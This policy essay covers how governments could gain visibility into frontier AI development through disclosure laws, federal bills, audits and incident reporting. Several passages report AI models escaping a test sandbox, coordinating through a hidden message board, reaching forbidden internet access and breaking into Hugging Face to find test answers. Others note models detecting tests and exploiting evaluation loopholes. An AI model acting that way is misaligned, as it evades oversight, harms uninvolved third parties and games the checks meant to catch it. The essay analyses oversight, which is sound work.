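# Government visibility into frontier AI development: how states could notice danger early, and the risks of giving them the means

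## Why governments know little about frontier AI and what knowing more could prevent

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few private companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models and know much more than any government about what the models can do, how the companies' own staff use them and what has gone wrong. Visibility is a government's ability to learn, in time to act, what developers are building, what the systems can do and where they have failed. To gain it, governments can require companies to disclose information or report incidents, test models themselves, protect employees who come forward, and track the specialised chips that the models run on.

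Governments were the first to know about some earlier strategic technologies because they did the work themselves. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where government laboratories such as Los Alamos led, and with the early internet, which grew out of Pentagon research. By its figures, the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, and the private sector owns almost 94 percent of that. Expertise has also become concentrated in a handful of companies.

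A serious objection to closing the gap is that information that lets a state prevent harm also lets it watch people, coerce companies or take the technology for its own ends. An early proposal for monitoring, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), cited the adage that information is power as a point in its favour. By 2026 the US government was using some of that power. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model, and had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking ability. Even if both interventions were wise, officials who know what an unreleased model can do are in a position to decide who gets it. The White House has since announced a framework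 for evaluating frontier models but has not published it, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so outsiders cannot check what standard it applies.

### From training run to release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition includes models not yet proven dangerous because nobody can reliably tell beforehand which model will help an amateur make a pathogen, and a definition limited to proven danger would take effect too late. Narrow systems, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules, fall outside the definition however dangerous they are.

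The paper conceded that its wording was too loose for a statute and suggested starting with models that take a very large amount of compute to train. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Other legal definitions depend on the developer's size or on what the model does in tests.

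*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that drew on nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how a developer makes a frontier model. In pre-training, the company feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, it refines the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check. Throughout, the company knows what data and methods it is using, how much compute, and for what purpose, while an outsider might see only that a data centre is busy.

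Developers also test their models during development. They learn whether a model can discover software vulnerabilities or explain laboratory protocols to a beginner, how much effort it took to draw the ability out, and which tests nobody ran. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer can miss a dangerous capability. A government that relies on the developer's findings will miss it too.

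Then, often before any release, the company puts the model to work on its own business. This is internal deployment, and here the difference in knowledge is widest. Employees often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to read the company's code or launch training runs, according to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what a developer could tell outsiders about this stage:

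- how long its agents work without human steering, from seconds to days
- what proportion of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews
- how much of its computing goes to internal models
- roughly how many employees have access to them, and how senior they are

Companies occasionally volunteer this kind of information. Anthropic, for example, chose to disclose that its staff saw an average fourfold productivity gain from a model called Mythos Preview.

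After a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so regulators lack the information they need to oversee a company, and only oversight could compel the company to provide it. Even after release, only the developer has most of the records of who asks the model for what. The period before release may also matter more in future. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interview participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. One participant called internal-only deployment a big risk factor because "there's just less information".

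There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and a published description of a safeguard can help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around it. These are reasons to limit who receives the information and how detailed it is, but governments may still need it.

### Four pathways to catastrophe

Misuse is the pathway in which people use an AI system to do harm. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model Claude this way in a cyber-espionage campaign that came to light in November 2025. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Claude executed most of the operations on its own while humans directed and oversaw them.

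In an accident, something fails even though nobody intends harm and the system has no harmful goal of its own. Kwon and Casper give the example of an employee who has permission to reconfigure an internal AI system and mistakenly gives it a harmful goal through a badly designed prompt. If the system can also modify production software, the mistake spreads at machine speed.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models broke out of the sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and reached the internet. Without being told to, they then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Covino and colleagues call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish on their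 own.

In a power grab, a small group inside a company or a government uses AI to take or keep power illegitimately. Hypothetically, a few executives who control a model far stronger than anything on the market could alter its instructions so that it serves them, then use it against rivals, regulators or an election. Charnock and colleagues say the risks of internal deployment include the concentration of power within laboratories and misuse by insiders whom no outsider oversees.

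The two real events were far from catastrophic, but a worse event of the same kind would probably begin in much the same way.

### Visibility as a protective factor

Government visibility into frontier AI is a protective factor, a condition that lowers risk without removing the hazard. A government that learns about a dangerous model still has to deal with it. Visibility is also cross-pathway, meaning that it helps against several pathways to harm at once, mainly because very different dangers look alike at first.

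When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that an AI agent system was responsible, but it did not know which model, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On that evidence, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could have been directing the system, though it turned out that no person was. OpenAI first understood the event mainly as a security matter and later came to see misalignment behind it, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

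An official with a full account of that one event would have learned of a failed sandbox, a misaligned model, a test with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased model more capable than any OpenAI had put on sale. In a different case, the same form could have revealed a terrorist customer. Routine questions can also help a regulator detect several kinds of danger. Asking who can use a company's strongest internal model and how much computing power it uses, for example, could help detect insider theft, careless supervision, or a secret project.

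Company reporting protects against some threats better than others. A company has its own reasons to report a terrorist among its customers. Executives planning a power grab have no such reason to report themselves, and they would sign the company's report. A government needs sources outside those executives' control to detect their plans.

### Five steps between a danger and a response

For visibility to prevent anything, all of the following has to happen:

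1. The danger leaves a trace, such as a log entry, a test result or a purchase of chips.
2. Someone notices the trace and sees that it matters.
3. A channel exists through which that person's knowledge reaches an official.
4. The official understands it.
5. Someone with authority acts while acting still helps.

A failure at any step defeats the rest. The chances multiply, so four excellent steps and one hopeless one give a hopeless result.

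The agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion left many signs of what they were doing, some of them weeks beforehand. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents began leaving one another messages in a shared software store on 12 May, and one of them obtained forbidden internet access on 26 May. An internal team observed both in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity put the store out of service, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The leaders handling it did not know about the improvised message board or what the messages meant. They fixed the faults they knew about and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and from 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery of its agents'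 involvement on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July, ten weeks after the first message.

Within the company, what the people who had seen something odd knew did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. A legal duty to report might not have helped in May, because those who would have filed the report did not yet understand what they had seen. No such federal duty existed. Covino and colleagues add that the event probably fell below the reporting thresholds of the state laws in California, Illinois and New York, which left officials dependent on what OpenAI volunteered. The victim raised the alarm before OpenAI did, and there would have been no victim to raise it if the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own network.

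If the news does reach an official, the government then needs three capacities, according to Egan and colleagues: situational awareness, the ability to change policy quickly, and practised incident response. An agency with good analysts but no authority can monitor events but can't act on them.

How much time officials have to act depends heavily on when they learn of a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it once it is trained, and the files of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that once a dangerous model exists, no state may be able to prove to another that every copy is gone. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, but the difference between training and running a model doesn't depend on that aim.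 Copies can also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, as Anderljung and colleagues record.

### Three early proposals

In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark were worried about facial recognition, deepfakes and biased software. They proposed that governments build a permanent capacity of their own to measure AI systems repeatedly, partly to get early warning of problems. The measurements would rely mostly on public sources: benchmark scores, research papers, tests of commercial products, and estimates of who was using large amounts of compute. Without this capacity, they predicted, the gap between governments and industry would widen until some deployment surprised officials and led to hurried, ill-informed laws.

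They also set a limit that later authors dropped. In a footnote, they say that governments should see what an ordinary customer could see and should not seek privileged access to companies' intellectual property, although elsewhere the paper allows confidential exchanges about security threats. This limit was reasonable while most of what mattered was on the market or in published papers, but it keeps governments from seeing models that no customer can buy. Their warning that a measurement body might have no connection to the people who make decisions has held up better. To avoid this, they advised starting with small pilot projects that some part of government had asked for.

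Two years later Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed that regulators look inside the companies. They treated visibility as one of three building blocks of regulation, alongside safety standards and ways of enforcing them. Regulators could get it through voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The group noted that developers use models internally before releasing them widely, so a model can have significant effects, or be stolen, before any rule about release applies. They wanted regulators to collect only information that was clearly necessary and to let few people see it.

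*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes who should receive which information about frontier AI. Only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs. Governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute reports of their own would receive information about test results, safeguards, incidents and near misses (events that could easily have caused harm but didn't). The paper cautions that a duty to disclose test results might discourage companies from testing thoroughly, and suggests safe harbours, rules that limit the legal consequences for a company that reports.

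They asked that any government body receiving the information be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it, and do so impartially. The impartiality requirement addresses a risk they had listed, that the intended recipients might misuse what they learn, but they offered no test for impartiality. They also left open whether a company should report a set number of days before release or on reaching some level of capability. The 2023 executive order had been similarly inexact, requiring "information, reports, or records" on the training of powerful models without specifying what those had to contain.

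## What developers must tell governments

A disclosure duty is a legal requirement to give an authority certain information at certain times. How much visibility it gives a government depends on which companies it covers, what they must file, how often and with which office, who checks the filings, and what the penalties are for false or missing ones.

The first US attempt left several of these details open. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to report if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Their reports had to cover their training runs, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very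 large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Every quarter, a company would tell the bureau whether it had trained a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

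The six-month look-ahead was probably the rule's best feature, because officials would have heard about a training run before it started. But like later laws, the rule left each company to work out whether it was covered, and an office that doesn't know about a training run can't notice that a filing is missing.

### The laws on the books

With no federal duty in place, the states wrote their own. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, compares nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals. Under all nine, developers must assess and reduce a model's risks, write a safety framework and publish it, at least in redacted form. A safety framework is a company's own account of which severe risks it watches for, how it tests for them and what it will do if a test goes badly. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required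 developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement.

California's next attempt, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, together with its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any significant change to it within 30 days.

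The large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from public records requests, so in principle a company can be franker in them than on its website. However, the requirement covers only assessments a company has made, so one that makes few has little to summarise, although its framework must still explain how it manages the risk from internal use.

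New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, ended up close to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which has the same basic structure. According to the *AI Washington Report* (2026), a monthly briefing from the law firm Mintz, it is the first state law to require an annual independent audit. CSIS records that New York's bill originally required outside evaluation but the requirement was dropped, and that California's legislators added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. The New York and California laws now only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

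The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter sends its safety framework and a detailed report on each model to the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

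| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Size test for the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | None |
| Who receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
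| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's enforcement powers began only four months ago, in August. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines, including for misleading answers. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

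The penalties differ even more than the thresholds do. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large in California, and it is negligible for the leading developers. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could owe the EU €300 million. If a report would reveal something embarrassing, a company that considered only money might well withhold it and pay California's fine. But companies also have to consider their reputation and their lawyers' advice, which may deter them more than the fine.

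*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, appeared about a year after California passed SB 53. It treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence: companies design their own risk management and disclose it, and public bodies check their claims. But much of the system for checking them does not exist yet. The report lists basic choices that California faces at the start of implementation, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how to triage incident information. It also concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models. People who could do this work are in short supply, and developers want them too. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives the filings, another has gone to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone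 to OpenAI.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk also limits what officials can learn. California defines it as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control. This definition covers misuse and misalignment fairly well, and some accidents, but covers power grabs badly. Executives who used an obedient model to gain political control would not obviously meet it, and the law explicitly excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

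### Internal deployment and automated research

Because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, a report at release can come too late. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore proposes counting internal use as deployment, so that a company can't postpone its obligations by withholding a model from release.

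Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. If models take over designing and training their successors, each generation could help produce the next one faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. How far this process would go is disputed.

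Also in September, 22 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, published a paper asking for mandatory reporting. People in those jobs have an unusually good view of what is going on, and they were asking for a duty that would fall on their own employers. (It would fall on their competitors too, which makes the request less of a sacrifice than it looks.)

ARI gives three reasons for treating research automation differently from other risks. It can speed up the development of every other dangerous capability, perhaps faster than regulators can revise their standards. Human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so disclosure becomes more necessary just as the people who could explain what is happening become less involved. Finally, companies hold the evidence on whether self-improvement accelerates or stalls, and they have an incentive to keep it private.

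ARI proposes reports modelled on those that US-listed companies file with the financial regulator. Each developer would report on its research automation every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. The filings would be confidential, with public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. The filings would be based on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work and the share of the AI's outputs that a human reviews. A company's own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work its AI replaced, would only supplement these figures.

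Anthropic used ratings from its own models to produce its 26 percent figure. Another company could define "led" differently and report 10 percent or 60 percent for the same work. The figure is still informative, particularly its rise since February, because a company's results can be compared over time if it keeps the same method. But an official couldn't use such figures to tell which of two companies had automated more of its research.

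A count of reviewed outputs can mislead too, because it would include a thousand changes that one employee approved in an afternoon. ARI would also have companies report whether people can and do intervene before an AI's work enters the wider research process, and whether supervisors have time to assess that work given its volume and speed. These questions are harder to answer with a number, and an examiner would probably have to watch the work for a while to judge the answers.

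OpenAI agrees that policymakers have little visibility into recursive self-improvement. Its blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), calls such self-improvement potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade. OpenAI proposes that developers share measurements with CAISSI (called CAISI until 2026), the US government's AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST. Outside assessors certified by CAISSI would periodically check those measurements, developers' internal deployments, and how developers monitor those deployments. OpenAI would leave CAISSI to work out the measurements with developers and researchers, whereas ARI already names some.

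### The federal proposals

A first draft, the Great American AI Act, came out in June 2026 after months of negotiation between Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the legal research group LawAI, Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could displace the laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 23 July the two representatives introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act.

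By December there were three serious bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026): Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte no longer formally sponsors; the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House; and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

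The proposals differ most on who would examine developers. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. FRONTIER and MONITOR would both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers on the public's behalf. ARI's plan starts with government examiners because ARI judges that no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. The plan would allow private verifiers later, one type of risk at a time, after the regulator certified that there were enough of them. The government would always conduct some examinations itself, partly so that its staff could judge the quality of the private work.

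OpenAI proposes that outside auditors check every year whether a developer complies with its obligations, and that CAISSI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the staff. CAISSI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISSI ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that such a review constrains developers only as far as the agency has the capacity to carry it out. It added that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry that would have to start from nothing. The objection about capacity seems right to me, since a developer would have little reason to help an understaffed agency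 finish on time.

The proposals also differ in what the government could do with the information. MONITOR would require a licence for each advanced model before release. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three bills and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act includes such standards and would also let CAISSI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISSI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. CAISSI could not enforce such a ban without measuring research automation, so the bill would make the disclosures much more valuable, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to understate how much of their research is automated.

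The bill's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. AI development can change a lot in that time. Anthropic estimates that Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in six months.

ARI would put tighter limits on emergency powers. An order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI says the Trump administration now regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. The White House is also moving ahead of Congress on audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI formed in autumn 2026, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire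 external safety auditors.

Companies have also proposed rules of their own. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's blueprint would replace state laws on frontier safety with a single federal law. It would also limit incident reports to "deployed models". This would arguably have excluded the Hugging Face break-in a month later, because the models involved were still being tested.

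### Objections and replies

Critics of these laws complain that a company's description of itself can be uninformative. A developer could promise in its framework to run one short test for bioweapons knowledge before each release, and then run it. An auditor who checked only for compliance would have to pass the developer, because it told the truth and kept its promise. ARI distinguishes whether a company follows its framework from whether the framework is good enough, and would never let a private verifier decide the second question. It notes that state laws don't guarantee an adequate framework. In a letter to Senate leaders in September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into whether companies keep their commitments.

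Defenders of SB 53 can reply that making companies publish their promises has some effect in itself, because researchers and journalists can compare those promises with competitors', and the state can fine a company for breaking or lying about them. According to the Carnegie account, the law is meant to gather evidence for better rules later. This is a fair defence of a first law, but it gets weaker each year that passes without those rules.

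The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to let a licensed verifier assess whether their safeguards were adequate. It defines adequate to mean that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is generous because a company could justify a great deal of risk by predicting that its model will cure several diseases, and the company would supply most of the evidence for that prediction.

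Stricter checks might also make companies less candid. To limit this, ARI proposes penalising knowingly false statements and missing records, but never a truthful disclosure alone, and protecting companies that correct their own errors in good faith. A truthful filing could still lead to an examination or stricter reporting, so a company worried about either would have some reason to be vague.

The opposite complaint is that filings cost too much. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in a draft federal statute that a growing patchwork of state rules discourages innovation and fragments safety practices, and that startups and open-source developers suffer most. The point about startups is weak against the laws that passed, because California and New York impose their main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument about the patchwork is stronger, because three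 states could come to interpret similar words differently. ARI would let compliance with a federal duty satisfy any state duty that covered the same conduct and was no stricter. This would remove most of the duplication while keeping the stricter state laws.

CSIS found that the bills that became law were the modest ones, which mirrored what the industry was already doing. That explains why they are easy to comply with and why they tell governments so little that is new. A company can publish a framework it has already written with almost no effort. Providing quarterly measurements of research automation or hosting government evaluators on site would be a greater burden, because the company would have to produce or reveal something it otherwise wouldn't. It is hard to give governments much better visibility without a significant burden on developers, but that burden seems easier to accept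 than poor visibility when it falls on a handful of companies that spend billions on AI.

A deeper objection is that all these laws apply to a company because of a particular model it develops, while many of the dangers come from the company itself: poor security, careless supervision of thousands of AI agents, or a few executives with sole control of a powerful system. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that the law should apply to large developers as companies, identified for example by how much they spend on AI research. Bank regulators already work this way, examining how a bank manages risk as well as the individual loans it makes. ARI also draws on bank regulation in proposing a standing oversight team like the one the Federal Reserve uses for the largest banks.

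Most of the American laws and bills consider a company's size, but they use it to exempt smaller companies. California's main duties apply only to developers that have both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A startup that raised several billion dollars, trained an extremely capable model and used it only for its own research would have no revenue, so it would owe California no framework and no summary of internal risk. It would also escape the main duties in the July FRONTIER text, which apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue over three years. Yet outsiders would know least about such a company. ARI's test would cover it, because that test combines the 10^26 threshold with $100 million in annual spending on training and ignores revenue.

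ARI's test would still miss a company that spent billions on many models just below the threshold, and the threshold becomes a weaker guide to capability as developers get more from the same compute. A pure spending test would catch that company, but it would miss a small group working with stolen or freely available weights, and it would cover firms whose large AI budgets go to harmless products. It would also give officials a reason to look at almost anything a large developer does, whereas a duty to report on one model would limit their inquiries to that model. Governments could reduce these gaps by covering any company that has either a large training run or very high spending. Companies that meet only the spending test, including those with no customers, could begin with a short registration.

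## Reporting incidents and near misses

Quarterly summaries and release reports arrive on a schedule, whether or not anything has happened. A company files an incident report because something has gone wrong, or nearly has, so the report describes what a model actually did and not just what its developer expected. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this formal notice to a government body from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. For an incident to make anyone safer, people have to get through seven steps:

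1. Someone detects the event. If nobody does, there is nothing to report and the model may well do the same thing again.
2. Someone classifies it. Staff who mistake an escape attempt for an outage will restore the service and move on.
3. The company notifies the government and anyone it has harmed. Until then, victims can't protect themselves and officials can't warn other likely victims.
4. The company preserves the evidence. Without the logs and the exact version of the model, an investigator may be able to show that something happened but not why.
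5. Investigators work out the cause. If they stop at the immediate fault, the company closes one loophole and leaves whatever made the model look for loopholes.
6. The company corrects the cause and checks the correction before restarting its agents. If it restarts them too soon, the next incident can be worse.
7. Other developers learn the lesson. Otherwise each of them has to have the accident itself.

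Most legal rules concern the third step and set a deadline for giving notice. In the best-documented cases of 2026, most of the delay occurred before the companies reached that step.

### What counts as an incident

The US government's definitions come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance published in October for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. NIST's testing centre, CAISSI, wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic espionage and code-breaking, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

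They define a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. It can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

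A cybersecurity incident, by NIST's older definition, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system without lawful authority, or violates security rules. A control incident comes from an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without instructions causes both. Thieves who steal a model's weights cause only a cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes unauthorised payments or contacts strangers without permission may cause a control incident that involves no hacking.

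The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that the operator ordered. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies also do not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident, because an adversary directed them. The category therefore covers misalignment well but is a poor fit for misuse. It leaves out power grabs altogether, since a model that helps an executive seize control on request is following its operator's instructions.

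The agencies do not say how serious an action has to be to count as "significant". They ask each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, one company could report an event that another would log as a bug.

Developers that follow the guidance notify the government, the affected parties and the public. The guidance creates channels for sharing information about both incidents and near misses with the three agencies, as Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains. To have something worth sending, a developer should also:

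- preserve evidence and keep logs that resist tampering
- reconstruct what the agents did
- analyse the root cause
- write an after-action report
- strengthen its controls before the agents resume work

All of this is voluntary, and a developer that ignores it breaks no law.

### What the law requires

The binding duties are in state and European law, and they generally begin at a much higher level of harm. California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are deaths or bodily injuries caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by the developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic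 risk. The report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
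| Deadline for the first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Under the European Code, a company has ten days to report a death but only two to report a failure of the power grid, possibly because the early deadlines are meant to help stop something that is still spreading. The Code also calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

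All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, or of its model's role in it. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore miss an incident for months and still report it on time.

US federal law imposes no general duty to report dangerous model behaviour, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states have laws on leaks of personal data. A company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to publish it if no data leaked and no investor or consumer lost anything.

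Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would fill part of this gap. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. The department would pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The bill leaves the hardest question, which models the duty covers and how serious an event has to be, for the department to decide later.

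An earlier proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), avoids the need for a list of harms. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is safe enough. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. This definition includes near misses. If a sandbox nearly failed, for example, that would weaken the claim that it is secure. But a company that made vague claims would have few incidents to report. The case also might not exist yet when something goes wrong in testing, since the developer would write it before public release.

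### The Hugging Face breach

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. At Hugging Face, the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

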